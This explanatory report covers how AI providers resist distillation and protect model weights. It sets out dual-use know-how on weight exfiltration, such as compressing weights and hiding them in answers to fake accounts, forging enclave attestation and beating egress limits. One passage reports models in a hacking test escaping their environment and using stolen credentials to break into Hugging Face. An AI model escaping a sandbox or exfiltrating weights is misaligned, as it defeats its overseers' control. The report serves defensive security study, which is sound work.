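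A company that uses a model to sort its customers' emails sends the same instructions all day, so a high volume of similar requests doesn't prove distillation. But that company's requests concern its own business, and it has no reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts. A distiller's requests concentrate on whatever is most useful for training, such as programming. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, subscriptions with far more usage than expected for their price, and accounts with as much traffic as a large enterprise.

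These signals can all have innocent explanations. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common distillation method also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

### Linking accounts

Limiting requests per account does little against a distiller with thousands of accounts. During the two-day peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, the users involved averaged fewer than four extraction requests each. The accounts that Moonshot used to relay requests to Claude averaged fewer than six requests a day. A cap low enough to stop either campaign would also have locked out ordinary customers.

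The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together and count their usage jointly. It can use the same clues that helped Anthropic attribute campaigns to labs, such as shared payment methods and IP addresses. KultureGeek also lists similar wording. Any one of these clues can mislead. Everyone at a university may share an IP address, for example. The evidence is much stronger when several clues coincide.

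Links can also form chains. If one account shares a payment card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, the provider may group all three even though the first and third have nothing in common. This helps uncover large networks, but one mistaken link can group an innocent customer with distillers.

Providers have also made it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. In early November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Companies share technical indicators, such as suspicious addresses, because a campaign that loses access to one provider may move to another.

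### What a false-positive rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic says its classifier for attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Whether most of its flags are correct depends on how common real attempts are. If q is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, d the share of attempts the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate, then

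share of flags that are correct = dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and its classifier catches 95% of distillation attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests.

| Extraction attempts per day | Attempts caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

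The same classifier is right about nine flags in ten during a large campaign and wrong about nine in ten on a quiet day.

A provider might reasonably block a single request on this evidence, but it needs more before it bans an account. If 20,000 honest customers each sent 50 requests a day, about 980 of them would have at least one request flagged, while only about 24 would have two or more. This assumes that errors occur at random, but in practice an honest customer whose software always sends the same kind of prompt may trigger the same error repeatedly.

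### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. The methods combined a two-stage classifier, limits on moving encrypted reasoning between models and accounts, and faster action against accounts involved in distillation.

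The classifier covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. It looks for both direct requests and indirect ones, such as a request to translate earlier reasoning into another language. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external testers attack the filters, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

Screening in two stages can take much less computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for stopping jailbreaks rather than distillation. A lightweight detector screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier, and the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic and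 the system refused 0.05%. The distillation classifier may differ in its details.

Accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction face lower usage limits or a ban. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. The limits on encrypted reasoning make these bans more effective. According to Anthropic's support site, the limits make it harder for distillers to move transcripts from a banned account to a new one.

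Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes trial and error more expensive. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of its safeguards.

The reported fall of 90% to 99% is in Anthropic's estimate of how many reasoning tokens identified distillers extracted on its own platform. If some distillers switched to a method Anthropic couldn't detect, the estimate would fall even though they were still extracting reasoning. The estimate also leaves out visible answers, which remain useful for training, and anything distillers collected from other companies' models.

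A large fall is plausible because Anthropic had blocked an easy way to get exact reasoning, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Anthropic says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

### OpenAI's weekly enforcement

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation. The pace rose considerably over the summer. In a busy week, the number may be about the same as the 24,000 accounts used across the three campaigns Anthropic described in February.

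When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts, according to OKDIARIO. It also trains its models to refuse extraction requests and uses classifiers to check incoming requests and outgoing text, including data that a model sends to tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring of related networks after the July campaign.

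The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of success, because a reseller that can quickly replace a banned account adds to the total without losing much access. Better measures would be how many answers a distiller obtained before each ban and how much each replacement account cost.

### Choosing words that make a student worse

A provider can also change what a distiller learns from each answer. A model usually has several good ways to continue a sentence, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes favouring the ones that would most harm a student model trained on them.

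Under their method, the teacher picks token v with a probability proportional to

exp(ln P(v)/τ + λΔ(v))

where P(v) is again the teacher's ordinary probability for v, and τ is the temperature, the usual setting for randomness. Δ(v) measures how much a small training step on v would raise a student's loss on a chosen task, such as a set of mathematics problems. The provider uses λ to decide how much this matters, and setting it to zero gives ordinary sampling.

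Suppose the teacher gives two suitable tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with τ = 1, and that λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the token that harms the student is now the more likely one. A probability near zero would stay near zero, which keeps the text sensible.

The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it calculates Δ using a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. Trying a training step for every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut that needs just one such calculation in advance. The provider works out which change to the proxy's weights would raise its loss fastest, then saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction. Then

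Δ(v) ≈ (ln S₂(v) − ln S₁(v)) / ε

where S₁(v) and S₂(v) are the probabilities from the original proxy and the worsened copy, and ε is the size of the move. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token pushes a student towards the worsened copy. Each new token needs only one extra pass through each version of the proxy.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly, while training on its reasoning left the student worse than before. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20%. The method worked even though the proxy and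 the student came from different model families.

These results are promising for a provider that shows its reasoning, but the distiller in the experiment was passive. A real distiller could have another model rewrite the text, replacing many of the harmful word choices, or give less weight to harmful examples, as the adaptive student in *The Distillation Game* does. Paying customers also get a less accurate model whenever λ is high enough to hinder distillation.

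### Testing simpler changes to the answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang altered the answers in different ways, trained a student model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set, and tested the students on mathematics, coding and conversation. A student trained on unaltered answers scored 67.8% in mathematics, 91.5% in coding and 8.20 out of 10 in conversation.

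| Defence | Versions tested | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by another model | Three strengths | Almost none; 69.4% in mathematics at full strength |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 5%, 15% and 30% of prompts | Conversation fell to 7.63 at 30%, but coding rose to 93.9% |
| Cutting answers short | 512 and 1,024 tokens | No score fell by more than 7% of its original value |
| Removing the reasoning | Final answer or bare code only | Mathematics fell to 31.4%, while coding rose slightly |

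Removing the reasoning affected mathematics and programming differently because a final answer in mathematics, such as "42", contains none of the steps that led to it. A program is itself a list of steps, so a student model can still learn from it after the provider removes the explanation and comments.

Jiang concludes that changing the output is generally not enough to prevent distillation. Jiang's experiment supports this less strongly than it seems, at least in mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same student model scored 71.2% on the same mathematics benchmark before any training. The tests may have differed, but Jiang's undefended student probably gained little or no mathematical ability from its teacher, so a defence had little to take away. The drop to 31.4% may mostly show that training on bare answers taught a capable model to stop working through problems. A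 distiller who noticed the drop could discard that student and keep the original model.

Jiang also tested only a naive distiller who asks each question once and trains on the answer without checking it. A distiller who checks answers to mathematics problems against known solutions would remove many of the deliberately wrong ones. Corrupting 30% of answers at random would hurt honest customers more than this distiller, because about 30% of the answers they receive would be wrong.

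### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider could limit that harm by altering answers only for suspected distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory, where they tell companies to "subtly alter responses" so that copiers gain less.

According to the news digest Goargula AI News (2026), Anthropic apologised in June for silently degrading Claude Fable 5's answers when it suspected distillation. Researchers and competitors had objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic said invisible safeguards were easier to target narrowly and quicker to release, but it had made the wrong trade-off. It said it would instead send suspected distillation queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

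Its programming tool, Claude Code, may also use fake tool definitions that make recorded sessions less useful as training data, according to LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code's source code.

The argument for secrecy is that a distiller who is refused knows to try something else, while one who gets subtly worse answers may train on them. But the same advisory says that Chinese labs have sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A lab can also send the same question from two accounts and compare the replies. A wrongly suspected customer is much less likely to run such checks and may rely on the altered answer. In the example above, about 1,000 legitimate requests a day would get altered answers.

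Switching visibly to an older model is fairer, because honest customers know they received a weaker answer and can complain. But distillers also learn that the provider has noticed them, and they still get answers from a capable model. Hidden alteration is easiest to justify when several kinds of evidence already tie an account to a distillation network. By then the provider could ban the account, although a distiller who doesn't know about the alteration has less reason to open another account.

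### The cost to wrongly suspected customers

Providers can also ban innocent customers. In *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer says the company banned an account used for database reports and image analysis. A week earlier, the customer had replaced the account's API key after noticing $100 of unexpected use. If the post is accurate, a thief may have used the key for distillation. The customer opened a second account, and OpenAI banned it for "Recidivism".

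Another customer, Yobelock, in *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, suspects that running more than 100 automated tests of marketing prompts triggered a ban, and reports waiting over two weeks for help. Nobody has verified either story, and someone who really was distilling would have reason to tell a similar one. Both stories fit the weakness described earlier, that repetitive but legitimate work resembles distillation.

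On 8 November, many more people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 机器之心 lists resellers and people sharing subscriptions among those most affected, but some users said they had only used ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared, so any connection with distillation is a guess. The article also mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated with an apology 11 days later. A ban that long could be very costly for a business that depends on the API.

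Charging for blocked requests adds a smaller burden, since customers may now pay for legitimate requests that Anthropic's classifier blocks.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

If detection fails, a provider that watermarks its model's answers may still be able to show later that another company trained on them. In a common scheme, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into green and red halves, then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

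Distillation trains a student to choose tokens as its teacher does, so the student may learn a weaker form of this preference. To test a suspected copy, the provider has it write T tokens and counts the green ones, g. For a model without the watermark, about half should be green, and the result

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

measures how far the count is from that expectation. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The same 52% in a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a z of only 1.3, which chance would match or exceed about one time in ten. A faint watermark can therefore become convincing with enough text. The tester must avoid counting repeated phrases over and over, because the formula assumes that each token is independent evidence.

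Unlike Panfilov and colleagues' comparison of Kimi K3 and Claude, such a test would let the provider calculate the chance of a false match. A positive result would still show only that watermarked text had influenced the student's training, not how much of the student's ability came from it. The developer might have collected that text through fraudulent accounts, or found it on web pages where customers had posted the model's answers. The student might also have learned from another model that had copied the original.

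Copiers could also weaken the evidence a watermark provides by rewording the answers. Jiang recommends that providers look to watermarking but did not test it. In the paraphrasing results, a 7-billion-parameter model reworded the teacher's answers as freely as it could without making them less useful for training. A copier could do the same to watermarked answers, replacing many of the teacher's word choices.

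The watermark may also be weakest in mathematics and code, where providers need it most, because often only one next token is correct, which leaves little room to favour green tokens.

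## Routes to the weight files on an inference server

An intruder who copies the weight file gets the whole model, without the provider's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

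### Why serving exposes the weights

A company can encrypt a weight file on disk and in transit between data centres. But a GPU needs the decrypted weights to answer a request, so on ordinary hardware they sit unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs. A popular model runs on many servers at once, and the provider can't isolate them from outside networks because customers have to reach them. Even RAND's strictest recommendations, which keep stored weights on a completely isolated network, make an exception for the copies that serve customers.

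Many inference servers belong to companies other than the model's developer. Developers rent computing power from cloud providers, and some also let those providers sell access to the model. The security of the weights then depends on the locks, staff and software of every company involved.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including the query-based methods described earlier. For most of them, it found a real attack on an organisation's computers, but the target was rarely an AI company. The list is therefore good evidence of what attackers can do in general, but weaker evidence of what they have done to AI developers.

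### Stolen credentials

An attacker with an employee's password or access token can log in as that employee. That login seldom gives direct access to the weights, so the attacker usually has to move from an ordinary account to one with more access. The attack can also start well outside the target system. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

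AI models can now carry out such attacks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they broke out of the test environment and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The reported losses were internal datasets and user credentials, not weights, but a human attacker with the same access could have looked for weights.

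Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so a thief needs more than one stolen login. It also limits employees' computers to approved programs, a control known as binary allowlisting.

### Insiders and partners

An insider already has permission to use the system and only needs a way to take the data out. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to a few dozen at most. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary or impractical. A company can avoid part of this dispute by giving researchers an interface that lets them run or fine-tune a model but not copy the weight file.

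In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its most capable models at the time, so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. This leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights, because Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

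Partners create a similar risk. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, reports that the group got in through an outside contractor's access. Using a model gives an attacker much less than having its weights, but the incident shows how a restriction can fail at a company the developer doesn't fully control.

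### Flaws in the serving software

If a flaw in the serving software lets an outsider run code on the server, that code can usually read whatever the software can read, including the weights.

In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed such a weakness in Triton, Nvidia's widely used program for serving models. An oversized request could trigger an error message containing the name of a private block of memory. An attacker could pass that name to a public memory-sharing feature, read and change the block's contents, and then take control of the server without logging in. Wiz listed model theft among the possible consequences, and Nvidia released a patch. A large provider would normally keep Triton behind its own gateway, so the flaw was most dangerous for companies that had connected it directly to the internet.

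Attackers also use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't patch. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic, and concluded that capable attackers probably hold several unreported ones at any time. Companies also have less time to install patches. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

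### Compromised suppliers

An intruder can get into a well-defended company's systems by tampering with software the company will install. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework many developers use to build and run models. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real component, and it sent files and login keys from their computers to the attacker.

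The attacker needed no access to the victims' networks. Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected, which limited the damage, but a similar package on an inference server would run on the same machine as the weights. RAND recommends that companies keep an inventory of their software and, at the highest level of security, use only programs written internally or by an extremely reliable supplier. Hardware and outside vendors need similar checks.

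### Physical access

Someone with physical access to a server can remove a drive, attach a recording device or measure the signals its chips give off. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also lists bribery of staff, an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building. No theft of a leading model's weights by physical intrusion is publicly known.

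Guards, visitor logs and searches for unauthorised devices protect against most of these attacks, but do little against the government of the country where the data centre is located. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies would find it much harder to defend themselves against intelligence services using state power in their own country.

### RAND's five security levels

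RAND grouped attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. It based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
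| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, limits on output enforced by hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Isolated storage, protection against side channels, eight layers |

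The levels summarise expert opinion and don't come from tests of whether the measures work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most disputed.

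RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres that would meet SL5.

### Which level the laboratories meet

Leading laboratories publish little that an outsider could use to check their security. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put the ASL-3 standard into effect with more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That roughly matches RAND's SL3, except that SL3 covers insiders more broadly.

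*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies as a group at roughly SL3, based on one outside analyst's judgement of public information, not an audit. The essay credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, including binary allowlisting and limits on outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforces those limits in its network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended, but did not require, security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra security for models with "Critical" abilities, even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

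Anthropic's plans have become more ambitious but not much easier to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the security roadmap it now publishes contains "public goals" rather than commitments. The policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from judging the plan.

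Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, partly to better protect its weights. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company was moving over 100 more employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and using highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a November essay that no incident had prompted the delay.

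Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, and it suggests that Anthropic considered its protection inadequate for the next model.

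### What hardware signals reveal

Hardware side channels leak information through the physical effects of computing. For example, an operation may take longer when its data isn't in the chip's fast memory, and a chip draws more power and emits stronger radio waves when it does more work. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) traces the published attacks back to the 1990s, when researchers used such signals to get secret keys out of smartcards.

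For neural networks, these signals have mostly revealed the architecture. A layer's type and size determine how long it runs and which operations it performs, so they affect the signal much more than a single weight, which changes it only slightly.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered model architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs models inside devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink, moved a probe over the chip to find the clearest signal, and recorded the radio emissions while a model ran. They then identified the model's layers one at a time. For each layer, they generated the signals of 5,530 possible configurations on the same kind of hardware and chose the configuration whose signal best matched the recording.

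They tested 18 image-processing models and recovered an average of 99.91% of the architectural settings, but no weights. They recovered every setting for 14 of the models and made small errors in the others. In MobileNet V2, for example, they got one of 308 settings wrong, identifying a layer of 965 units as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 75 layers would take more than nine days. The researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess some connections between layers that the signal didn't show.

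Kurian and colleagues list several other attacks that have recovered weights, most of them on microcontrollers, reprogrammable chips or networks whose weights have only two possible values. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes such an attack on the small Nvidia GPUs built into equipment that an attacker can buy and take apart, such as cameras and drones.

These results don't transfer easily to a data centre. The attacker would have to put a probe beside a guarded server, where each GPU may hold only part of a model and works on many customers' requests at once. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks were. For SL5, RAND still recommends adding noise and keeping response times constant, which would hide some of these signals but waste computing power.

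### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep weights secret even from the people who run the server. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read. It encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to main memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU extends this protection to the model's calculations. It encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU and blocks outside access to the GPU's own memory, but doesn't encrypt that memory.

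The weights arrive encrypted, and the server receives the decryption key only after attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. The developer's key server checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches an approved program. It also checks a similar report from the GPU. If these checks pass, it releases the decryption key, and the enclave decrypts the weights. If a cloud employee changes the serving software so that it saves a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key.

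Researchers at the company Phala Network found in 2024 that this mode slowed typical language-model requests on an H100 by less than 7% and barely slowed the largest models. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU. Large models do more computation for each byte moved, so they lose proportionately less time.

The enclave protects the weights from dishonest administrators, other customers on the same machine and an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but not from flaws in the approved software. An attacker who exploited a weakness like Triton's inside the enclave would find the weights already decrypted, because attestation proves only that the expected program is running, not that it is secure.

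RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production. Since then, Google has announced a confidential computing service that runs on H100 GPUs, and researchers have published a series of attacks on the technology, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

### TEE.fail and the manufacturers' replies

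TEE.fail, published in October 2025, defeats the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD, and through them Nvidia's. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data. The attack uses ordinary electronic parts that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes three minutes for the whole attack.

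The attack works because the processors' encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. The researchers worked out the secret attestation key by watching for repeats while the processor signed something.

With that key, a dishonest server operator can sign a false report. The developer's key server would then accept the machine as protected and release the key to the weights, while the model ran where the operator could read everything. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers showed they could pass Nvidia's check this way, because Nvidia's GPUs rely on the Intel or AMD enclave as their anchor of trust. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers but worked only on older DDR4 memory.

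Intel and AMD published advisories in response, but SC Media reports that neither plans to release a fix. Both companies say their products aren't designed to prevent this kind of physical attack. This limit is a much bigger problem for a developer that rents its servers than for one that owns and guards them, because the cloud provider's staff can open the rented machines, and they are among the people confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

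A developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular machines in data centres it has inspected. An attacker who extracted a key from any other server could not use it. The developer still needs guards, which RAND also requires at SL4.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's enclaves that uses only software. It also lists HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by observing how the encrypted contents of memory changed.

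### Known leaks and thefts

RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two". The first was the 2023 leak of LLaMA, which Meta had given to approved researchers. In the second, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already shared the files.

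Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hacker did get into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and the source code of Claude Code, a program that uses the company's models but does not contain their weights.

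The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who wants to use a model quietly has no reason to publish it, and a company may not notice the copying or may choose not to announce it. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and that many national security experts said the vast majority of the major state operations they know about never become public. However, a thief has to move a very large file out of the data centre, which gives the defender another chance to notice the theft.

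## Getting the weights out, and limits on outgoing data

Suppose an intruder already controls an inference server and can read the decrypted weights. Unless someone carries a drive out of the building, the file has to leave over the network. The time this takes is

time = file size / (compression ratio × permitted outflow)

At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file (a million megabytes) takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to transfer. If the intruder first compresses it 16-fold, the transfer takes about 17 hours.

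The defender can lengthen this time with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given period. If separate equipment enforces the cap, it holds even when the intruder controls all the software on the server. Anthropic listed egress controls among its ASL-3 security measures in May 2025.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for limits on outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, fit into small files, but a large model's weights can fill a terabyte or more. The text the model writes takes up very little space. Greenblatt expected the lifetime output of a company's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and hoped that compressing the answers could bring the total below that size. Greenblatt gave the idea a 25% chance of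 cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

Limits on outgoing data protect a heavily used model less, because they must allow more legitimate traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out a terabyte of data a day. If the limit were just high enough for that traffic, an intruder who could use the whole allowance would need only one day to copy out the weights.

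### Compressing a model in order to steal it

Companies already store many of the models they serve with fewer bits per weight, which often makes them two to four times smaller. They can't compress them much further, because the server needs accurate weights quickly for every token. Thieves can, because they need to decompress the file only once and can then spend a lot of computing time repairing the damage from compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps a thief in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

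They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the index of its closest match in a codebook, a shared list of typical groups. If a group has eight weights and the codebook has 256 entries, the index takes eight bits, or one bit per weight instead of the usual 16. Repeating the process on the remaining error makes the copy more accurate but takes more bits. After decompressing the model, they fine-tuned it to recover its abilities.

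The table gives the repaired models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
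| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Random weights given the same fine-tuning scored no better than guessing, so the smaller model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. The fine-tuning used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of what the model's developers had used to train it.

Brown and colleagues say attackers could compress weights 16-fold to 100-fold with minimal loss. Their results for the smaller model nearly support 16-fold compression. The larger model lost much more, perhaps because they repaired it with only 50 million tokens. The case for extreme compression depends mainly on Llama-3-70B, which they suggest a thief might shrink 160-fold. They measured only how far that model's compressed weights were from the originals and didn't test whether it could still answer questions.

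The gain is also smaller if the provider has already compressed the model. Going from four bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

### Sending the file to fake accounts

A terabyte sent to an unknown address would be easy to notice. Brown and colleagues therefore assumed that the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, and that the thief hides the weights inside the model's answers to fake accounts. The time in days is then

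time = compressed size / (E × N × s)

where E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion two-byte weights, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of 10%. Their estimates give these times:

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
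| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. A provider could therefore generate images, audio and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

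The researchers also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day, no matter how active the thief was. With text alone, compression would then raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. But 0.1% seems low for an operation that runs 200,000 fake accounts for six months. At 5% a day, even the compressed transfer would almost certainly fail.

### Protecting the weights themselves

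Brown and colleagues tested three ways to alter a model's weights so that they are harder to steal or their theft is easier to trace. In the first, they fine-tuned a small model to make its weights less correlated and so harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%.

The second, a moving-target defense, regularly rotates pairs of matrices in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But a thief can calculate the product of each pair, which never changes, and use it to convert the pieces to a common form. The researchers recovered a usable layer this way with little computation, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

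The third is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after fine-tuning the model. They consider it the most promising of the three, but it only helps investigators after a theft. The test also used only about 1/800 as much fine-tuning as they had used to repair the compressed Qwen2-1.5B, and they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark.

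### Making the answers smaller

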